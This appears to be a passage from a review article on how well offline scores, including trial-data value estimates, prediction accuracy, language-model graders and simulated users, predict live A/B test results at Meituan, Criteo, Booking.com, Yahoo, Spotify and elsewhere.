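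For the trial, shops offered a random discount each day for four weeks. Zhou and colleagues built the agents on the first two weeks and scored them on the last two, so the test allowed for some change over time. The marginal-return agent had a higher estimated value than two kinds of two-step agent, one based on a neural network and the other on causal forests. They then randomly assigned 310,000 shops to three groups, reshuffling them every week for four weeks. One group used the marginal-return agent, another the two-step agent with causal forests, and the third offered no discounts. The marginal-return agent brought in 14.3% more incremental orders and 13.6% more incremental sales by value than the two-step agent.

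These percentages compare incremental orders, meaning the extra orders each agent gained over the group without discounts. If the two-step agent raised orders by 10%, the marginal-return agent raised them by about 11.4%, so its total orders were only about 1.3% higher than the two-step agent's. With only two agents, a random guess at the winner would have been right half the time.

The paper's other offline results show that a ranking of methods on one dataset may not hold on another. In the Criteo advertising trial, a causal forest ranked people by benefit better than a simple one-model method did (AUUC of 0.849 versus 0.844), but in Meituan's own trial it did worse (0.747 versus 0.783).

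### Lower prediction error, worse decisions

Meituan's next paper provides the most direct evidence on prediction scores. In Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Decision Focused Causal Learning for Direct Counterfactual Marketing Optimization*, the agent offers each shop a discount of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%. If r̂ is the predicted number of orders and ĉ is the predicted cost for a given discount, the agent picks the discount with the highest value of

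r̂ − λ·ĉ,

where λ is the number of orders that each unit of spending has to bring in. A smaller budget requires a larger λ.

The ordinary two-step agent learns by minimizing squared error in r̂ and ĉ. Zhou and colleagues instead trained agents partly on the estimated value of their decisions, using the weighted average of matching trial records. This value changes only when a prediction moves far enough to change the chosen discount, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the usual training methods, which rely on the slope, don't work. One solution is to choose each discount with probability proportional to exp(r̂ − λ·ĉ). A "sharp" version puts nearly all of the probability on the best discount. A "threshold" version calculates how far each prediction would have to move to change the agent's choice and how that change would affect the estimated value.

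They used a two-week trial with 2.8 million records, building the agents on the first week and scoring them on the second. Six agents have both a squared error and an estimated value. In this table, the gain is the estimated increase in orders over the ordinary two-step agent, averaged over six budgets:

| Agent | Squared error | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.2625 | baseline |
| Two-step, constrained | 0.2639 | +0.16% |
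| Decision-trained, threshold | 0.2642 | +2.85% |
| Decision-trained, sharp | 0.2650 | +2.06% |
| Decision-trained, probabilities | 0.2678 | +1.98% |
| Decision-trained, constrained | 0.2703 | +1.26% |

The constrained agents have a built-in rule about how their predictions can change as the discount rises. The agent with the lowest error has the lowest estimated value. Across the six agents, the Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and estimated value is −0.43. This doesn't support using squared error as a proxy for value. It also doesn't show that accuracy lowers value, because with only six agents, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

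Among the four decision-trained agents in the table, lower error always goes with higher value. The negative correlation appears because the two agents trained only on prediction error have the lowest errors and the lowest values. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in the Criteo trial, where the ordinary two-step agent had the lowest prediction error but made the worst choices, while the three decision-trained agents ranked in the same order on both measures. A prediction score may therefore be useful for comparing agents trained in the same way, but it can be misleading when their training differs.

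A likely reason is that, as with patients' risks, shops differ far more in how many orders they get than in how much a discount changes that number.

In the live test, Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 310,000 shops each day for four weeks among the ordinary two-step agent, the marginal-return agent and a decision-trained agent. Compared with the two-step agent, the marginal-return agent brought in 1.32% more orders and the decision-trained agent 2.17% more. The agents had ranked the same way in the estimates from trial data. But the decision-trained agent's lead over the marginal-return agent, which was 1.2% in the first week and 1.4% in the second, fell to 0.7% in the third and zero in the fourth.

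The paper does not identify which version of the decision-trained agent ran live. If it was one of the three without the constraint, its predicted gain was 1.98%, 2.06% or 2.85%. The predicted gains also depend on the budget. For the marginal-return agent, they range from −0.2% at the lowest budget to 1.6% at a higher one, so its average prediction of 1.00% may be close to its live gain of 1.32% partly by luck.

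The marginal-return agent doesn't predict orders or costs, so it has no comparable squared error. Only the two-step and decision-trained agents have both a published prediction error and a result in the live tests that Yan cites. The two-step agent had a lower prediction error than any decision-trained version but brought in fewer orders.

### Five agents on 790,000 shops

A follow-up at Meituan gives the strongest support for using estimated policy value. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Decision-Focused Causal Learning for Large-Scale Marketing Optimization*, wanted to use the company's ordinary records as well as its trial data. For one discount campaign, they had 33.8 million ordinary records, which are confounded, but only 5 million from a trial.

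The new agent learns to predict orders and costs from the ordinary records. A second network adjusts what the agent learns about discounts that a shop did not offer, and is trained to make the agent's decisions score well on the trial records. The trial data thus correct for bias in the larger set of ordinary records. The offline test included two versions of the agent, one that uses probabilities to learn from decisions and one that uses thresholds.

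Zhang and colleagues deployed both versions, along with a decision-trained agent that used only trial data, an agent that reweights ordinary records with the help of trial data, and the ordinary two-step agent. They randomly divided 790,000 shops among the five every day for four weeks. This table gives the results together with those of the earlier tests:

| Test | Agent | Compared with | Estimate from trial data | Live result |
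|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Joint forest | No bonuses | Highest of six agents | +7.79% time |
| | Causal tree | No bonuses | Below joint forest | +6.87% time |
| | Separate forests | No bonuses | Below joint forest | +5.31% time |
| Zhou and colleagues (2022) | Marginal-return | Two-step, forests | Higher value | +14.3% incremental orders |
| Zhou and colleagues (2024) | Marginal-return | Two-step | +1.00% orders | +1.32% orders |
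| | Decision-trained | Two-step | +1.98% to +2.85% orders | +2.17% orders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reweighted | Two-step | +0.67% orders | +0.91% orders |
| | Decision-trained | Two-step | +1.53% orders | +1.80% orders |
| | New, probabilities | Two-step | +2.52% orders | +3.00% orders |
| | New, thresholds | Two-step | +2.49% orders | +3.22% orders |

In the last test, the predicted order matched the actual order except that the two versions of the new agent changed places. Their estimated values differed by just 0.03 percentage points, far less than the variation between training runs, so the offline test had in effect predicted a tie. The rank correlation across the five agents is 0.9, which a random ordering would match or exceed about 4% of the time. The ordinary correlation between predicted and realized gains is above 0.99.

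The predicted gains were also roughly the right size, though all four live gains were larger, possibly because the live test used a different baseline. The trial-data estimates in the table compare each agent with a two-step agent trained on trial data. The live test may have used a two-step agent trained on ordinary records, which scored 0.43% lower. If so, the predicted gains should be about 0.4 points higher, closer to the live results.

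The new agent with probabilities beat the two-step agent by 4.3% in the first week but by only 1.6% in the fourth. In every week, though, the two new versions did best, followed by the decision-trained agent, the reweighted agent and the two-step agent. In this campaign, the trial score was therefore a better guide to which agent to use than to how much money it would make in a given week.

Zhang and colleagues had scored 23 combinations of method and training data offline and deployed only five, none of which had scored very poorly. They did not deploy causal forests, which had scored 3.2% below the two-step agent. The offline results again depended on the campaign. The marginal-return method scored 0.59% above the two-step agent in this campaign but 0.28% below it in one that offered fixed amounts off, even though the method had won Meituan's first live test with that type of discount.

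### How much the company tests prove

In all four papers, a new agent from the company's own researchers won both the offline and the live test. If companies publish such papers only when this happens, the wins are weak evidence that the score predicts live results, and the order of the remaining agents is more informative. The two remaining agents in the 2024 test and the three in the 2025 test all finished in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in twelve. Kuaishou's two older agents may add a little evidence, but the description "basically consistent" is too vague to count.

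The sizes of the older agents' gains are better evidence. These agents were predicted to gain 0.67%, 1.00% and 1.53%, and they actually gained 0.91%, 1.32% and 1.80%. Wanting to publish a win for the new agent would not obviously bring the older agents' estimates so close to their actual gains.

However, agreement between the trial and the live tests does not show that Meituan sold more food. Both were randomized by shop, and shops compete for the same customers, so orders that merely move from one shop to another can be counted as a gain, as with Alibaba's coupons. The trial score would then correctly predict the live result, but both would overstate the increase in the company's total sales.

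The conditions were also unusually good for trial-data scores, and the outcome was available within days. The results support using estimated policy value to choose between discount agents on a platform that has just run a trial. They are much weaker evidence that a hospital could use a trial from another country to choose an agent to advise its doctors.

### Training on one experiment and testing in another

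A second experiment is a harder test of the trial score, because customers and conditions may have changed since the first. Three studies by marketing researchers used this design.

Dubé and Misra, in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), studied prices at the online recruiting company ZipRecruiter. In their first experiment, the company quoted random prices to new business customers, and they used the results to estimate how demand depends on price for different kinds of customer. They estimated that a better single price would raise profit by 55% and that personalized prices would add another 19%. They then checked these predictions by testing the new prices on other customers in a second experiment, but it compared too few pricing policies to show whether agents with higher scores generally do better.

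Most of the estimated gain came from raising a price that had been too low for everyone, which the company could have done without an agent that treats customers differently. An evaluator who compared the personalized prices only with the old price would have credited the agent with an 86% increase in profit, although the estimated benefit of personalization itself was much smaller. A large gain over current practice is therefore weak evidence that an agent can tell people apart.

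*Targeting Prospective Customers* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) used one large experiment to build seven targeting policies, each with a different machine-learning method, then tested them in a second experiment alongside policies that treated every customer the same. Methods that modeled how customers respond to an offer did best where the data from the first experiment matched the second well. Their advantage disappeared where the customers or their responses had changed, or where the data were less detailed. A method that makes the most of the information in a trial also loses more of its advantage when that information is out of date. Scoring the policies on held-out records from the first experiment could not have revealed this loss.

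Hitsch, Misra and Zhang, in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation* (2024), used data from two randomized catalog mailings a year apart. They built targeting policies on the first mailing and estimated the profit each would have made in the second. Every policy did better than mailing everyone or no one, and methods that directly estimated the effect of a catalog made considerably more than those that predicted spending with and without one. The policies could therefore still identify worthwhile customers a year later. However, these profits are estimates from trial data, and none of the policies was used to choose who got a catalog.

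## Recommender systems and language models: offline scores against live tests

The largest live comparison at Meituan covered five agents. Recommender systems choose the articles, products or videos a user sees, and the companies that run them test new versions constantly, so they can compare offline scores with live results across dozens of versions. These systems are harder to score than coupon agents because they choose among far more actions.

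### News articles on Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues' replay method scores an agent on the records where its choice matches a random one. They also checked the method against live results. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors. Another group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. Replaying this rule on the first group's records gave click rates very close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day. To get this match, the researchers had to count consecutive views of an article as one, because visitors in the live group saw the same winning article repeatedly, which may have made them less likely to click.

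Li and colleagues then tested three agents that learn. One showed everyone the most popular article, another showed the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third predicted clicks from each visitor's characteristics. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the logs did not record this, so replay could not match the live click rates exactly. They therefore divided each agent's replay click rate by its live click rate for each day. If this ratio is the same for two agents, replay preserves their relative performance.

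Li and colleagues plotted the simplest agent's daily ratio against each of the other agents' ratios. The slope was 1.019 for the group-based agent, over 16 days, and 1.113 for the individual one, over 18 days. They conclude that replay compares agents reliably, but the second slope leaves some doubt. If the fitted line passes through the origin, replay favored one agent over the other by about 11%. In a separate replay of three learning agents, the best had a click rate only 9.5% above the worst, a difference that an 11% error could reverse. The study also included too few agents for a useful correlation between replay scores and live results.

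### Thirty-nine tests at Criteo

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) made many more comparisons, using 39 past A/B tests of the system that picks products for Criteo's online advertisements. The logs were randomized because the system drew each ranking of products by chance, and it recorded the probability of each draw.

Offline scoring is difficult because there are so many possible rankings. Choosing and ordering five products out of 100 can be done in about nine billion ways. A new system may often choose a ranking that the old one almost never showed. The weight on such a record is the new system's probability of choosing that ranking divided by the old system's, so it can be enormous. Evaluators usually cap the weights, but in one of Criteo's tests the noise was acceptable only with a cap below 100, while guaranteeing a small bias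 required a cap above 10²³.

Capping removes part of the reward from the rankings that the new system prefers, so the estimate is too low. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights corrects for this if the missing part performs like the rest, which it may not. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, a new system raises the average reward from 10 to 12 for the 10% of customers who are registered and leaves it at 1 for everyone else, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But if the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the corrected estimate is 1.8, which is below the old system's 1.9, and the evaluator rejects an improvement. Correcting separately for groups of similar cases, or for each case, reduces this error.

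Gilotte and colleagues applied four versions of the estimate to the same logs, with a cap of 100:

| Correction for capping | Correlation with live gains | Offline winners that won live | Live winners missed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One for all cases | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| One per group of cases | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| One per case | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Random assignment alone was therefore not enough for a useful score. With 39 tests, the 95% interval around the best correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.70, and noise in both measurements probably makes the true correlation look weaker than it is. The best estimate would work reasonably well as a filter, since it missed only about one in six real improvements, but it could not replace the live test, because 44% of the versions it favored did not win. Gilotte and colleagues accept the false alarms because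 each one leads only to an unneeded A/B test, whereas an improvement rejected offline never reaches users.

### Better predictions at Booking.com

Bernardi and colleagues (2019), in *150 successful machine learning models*, compared prediction scores with business results at the travel site Booking.com. They compared each new model with one that had already proved its value in a randomized trial. The offline score was the relative gain in ROC-AUC or, for models that rank items, in mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. These scores measured accuracy, presumably on ordinary records, and did not estimate the value of decisions. A new randomized trial then measured the change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book.

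Across 23 comparisons, models with larger offline gains did not tend to produce larger business gains. The correlation between the two was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A particular feature may already bring in all the business it can. A model may get better at attracting clicks that don't lead to bookings. Some users may find very accurate predictions unsettling. The old and new models may also agree on most users. Motohashi (2019) gives an example of this in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a Japanese commentary on the study. Suppose the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of the old one's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but only 15% of cases get a different output, and a third of those get a worse one.

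A slower model can also reduce bookings. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%.

On these figures, plain accuracy was unrelated to live gains at Booking.com, while the best value estimate was moderately related to them at Criteo. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference between two correlations from samples of this size. But Criteo counted clicks both offline and live, whereas Booking.com's business metric was less closely related to what its models predicted. Booking.com also compared successful models with their intended replacements, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation. Criteo's uncorrected value estimate did no better than Booking.com's accuracy scores.

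A cleaner comparison would score the same agents by both estimated value and prediction error, then deploy all of them. Meituan's tests came closest to this, and they also favored estimated value.

### Ranking videos without random assignment

Many platforms have no randomized logs because their software always gives the same user the same ranking. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, studied a score that uses position in the ranking instead. Users are less likely to see an item further down the feed, so the score gives each logged reward, such as a like, the weight

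P(seen at new position) / P(seen at old position).

If 20% of users scroll as far as a video's old position and 80% would reach its new one, each like counts four times. This estimate is unbiased only under strong assumptions, including that position affects only whether users see a video and that the other videos in the feed don't affect how they respond to it.

The researchers compared the score with a week-long live test of two ranking systems on a social media platform with over 40 million users. They calculated correlations across days, not across systems. For explicit reactions such as likes in the main feed, the correlation was 0.98 for the old system and 0.91 for the new one. The old system had produced the logs, so its weights should have been close to 1 and a high correlation was almost guaranteed. For watching a video to the end, the correlation for the new system was only 0.17.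 The P values imply that each correlation is based on only five or six days.

An offline score can rise and fall with daily activity and still be higher for the wrong system. Jeunen and colleagues therefore also looked at 20 combinations of day and reward type in which the new system had clearly done better in the live test. The offline differences were generally in the same direction. However, all 20 combinations came from one pair of systems, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate tests would be.

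Researchers usually publish a normalized score, which divides each session's result by the best result possible for that session. Jeunen and colleagues prove that normalizing can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one user gets a reward of 1 from video A and 0 from video B, and another gets 1 from A and 2.5 from B. Showing both users B gives an average reward of 1.25, compared with 1.00 for A. But as a share of each user's best possible reward, B averages 0.50 and A averages 0.70. In the live test, the normalized score correlated negatively with daily rewards for both systems.

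### Language models graded before launch

Comparisons of offline scores with live tests increasingly involve products built on language models. A chatbot can write so many different replies that a new version's reply will almost never match one in the logs, so ordinary methods of estimating policy value do not work.

An evaluator can get around this by scoring a few broad choices instead of whole replies. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach, scoring its choice of tool and whether it answered briefly or in detail. Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall value, but seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Ozolcer and Bae had only seven users, whom they divided into four types, and they had to estimate the probabilities of the coach's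 choices because nobody had randomized them. They did not test the policies live.

More often, another language model grades the replies. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, a 2026 paper from the financial company Nubank, reports a strong positive correlation between such grades and live customer satisfaction across ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The two versions with the largest offline improvements, which cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. A version that barely improved offline gained almost nothing in satisfaction. But the developers had used the same grades to drop unpromising versions, and later versions added several features at once, so the ten results are not independent tests of the grades.

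*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall rating of proposed product changes and their results in live tests. The model's rating of correctness alone had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.74.

Even with correlations this high, most decisions would still need live tests. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calculated how many changes a company could launch or reject on an offline score alone. In one example, the true offline and live effects of past changes have a correlation of 0.77, and the company accepts a 10% risk of being wrong. It could launch 14% of changes and reject 6% without a live test, but would need one for the other 80%.

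This calculation assumes that the grader treats both versions alike. Suppose a new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. If the grader passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, and also passes 5% of bad replies from either, the two-point gain looks like a loss of a quarter of a percentage point. Grading more replies doesn't correct this, because the error is systematic.

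Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of the media site's randomized headline tests. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correcting for noise, differences in these ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks, so under the method every change went to a live test. The result shows that a precise offline score can be nearly useless for predicting the outcome a company cares about. It does not rule out that a language model could predict clicks, because GPT-4o-mini was rating clarity.

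A company that launches changes based on offline scores alone also stops learning whether those scores still predict live test results. Schultzberg recommends that the company keep running live tests on a random share of the changes it would otherwise launch without them.

### Simulating a whole experiment

Some researchers ask a language model to predict what the users in an experiment will do. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried this on 67 past comparisons from marketing tests at Amazon. For each comparison, they gave a model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked whether each would click on the old banner and on the new one. The difference between the two simulated click rates was the predicted result of the experiment.

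| Measure | Simulation | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the live result | 0.70 | 0.57 if always predicting a gain |
| Agreement on the probability of a gain | 0.70 | 0.75 if always answering 50% |
| Same launch decision | 0.41 | 0.33 if guessing |

The live results were noisy, so even repeating an experiment would reproduce its direction only 69% of the time. The simulation's 70% agreement is therefore about as high as anyone could expect to observe. But always predicting a gain would have been right in about 38 of the 67 comparisons, and the simulation, which was right in about 47, also leaned toward predicting gains. Hut and Masoero therefore don't consider the agreement clear evidence that the simulation can tell good banners from bad ones. The conference version of their paper, which lacks most of these comparisons, describes the same result as a directional signal.

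The simulation also overstated the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical effect. To correct this, Hut and Masoero simulated the period before each experiment, when customers' real behavior was already known, and learned how to adjust the predictions. On 16 of the experiments, this cut the squared error about 77-fold, after subtracting the noise in the live results.

That improvement does not mean the simulation became 77 times better at choosing banners, because shrinking exaggerated predictions can greatly reduce their error even if they still have the wrong sign. Suppose the true effect of every banner is +1% or −1%, and a simulation predicts +9% or −9% by coin flip. Its errors are 8 or 10 points, so its average squared error is 82. Predicting zero for every banner reduces the squared error to 1, an 82-fold improvement, but gives no information about which banners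 work.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify, reports the opposite bias. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini predict a typical reader's click rate for headlines in the Upworthy archive, and the raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. The different questions may explain why GPT-4o-mini understated effects while Amazon's model overstated them. Amazon's model had to decide whether a particular customer would click, and Hut and Masoero suggest that language models respond more decisively to differences than people do.

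Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* sets out two conditions for using such predictions in place of people. The first, surrogacy, applies Prentice's condition for surrogate endpoints to the model's prediction, after accounting for the user's characteristics. The second, comparability, requires the relationship between predictions and real behavior to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones.

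Researchers can test these conditions by holding out some past experiments. In one such test, a linear correction of the model's predictions missed the real effect by 3.8 standard errors, while more flexible methods, random forests and boosted trees, came within sampling error of it. Averaging several answers from the model also helped, because random variation between answers otherwise pulls the estimated effect toward zero.

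Matching the average effect across many headline tests is easier than predicting which headline will win each one. Spotify recommends using language models to screen out weak ideas or make human experiments more precise, while still running those experiments with people.

### Predicting an experiment and choosing for each person

An agent can predict an experiment's average result perfectly and still not help decide what to show each person. Suppose a new banner raises the click rate by two points for half of the customers and lowers it by two points for the other half. The average effect is zero, so a simulation that predicts zero is exactly right. But an agent that knows which customers are in which half can raise the overall click rate by one point by showing the banner only to the first half.

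An agent can also choose the right banner for each customer but mispredict the experiment. Suppose the new banner raises clicks by one point for 60% of customers and lowers them by three points for the rest. An agent that knows which banner suits each customer, but not by how much, will choose correctly for everybody and gain an average of 0.6 points over the old banner. But it could easily predict that the new banner will raise clicks in the experiment, because most customers respond better to it, when showing it to everyone lowers clicks by an average of 0.6 points.

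The two tasks also need different test data. To test whether an agent chooses well, an evaluator can hold out customers from one experiment, and a large experiment has thousands of them. Testing predictions of whole experiments requires holding out whole experiments, so Amazon's 67 comparisons are a small sample.

Random assignment also helps less with a new banner, because nobody has seen it yet and reweighting old records can't supply the missing clicks. The prediction assumes that the new banner will work like the old ones. Spotify's researchers point out that this assumption is least plausible for the most novel ideas, where a substitute for a live test would be most valuable.
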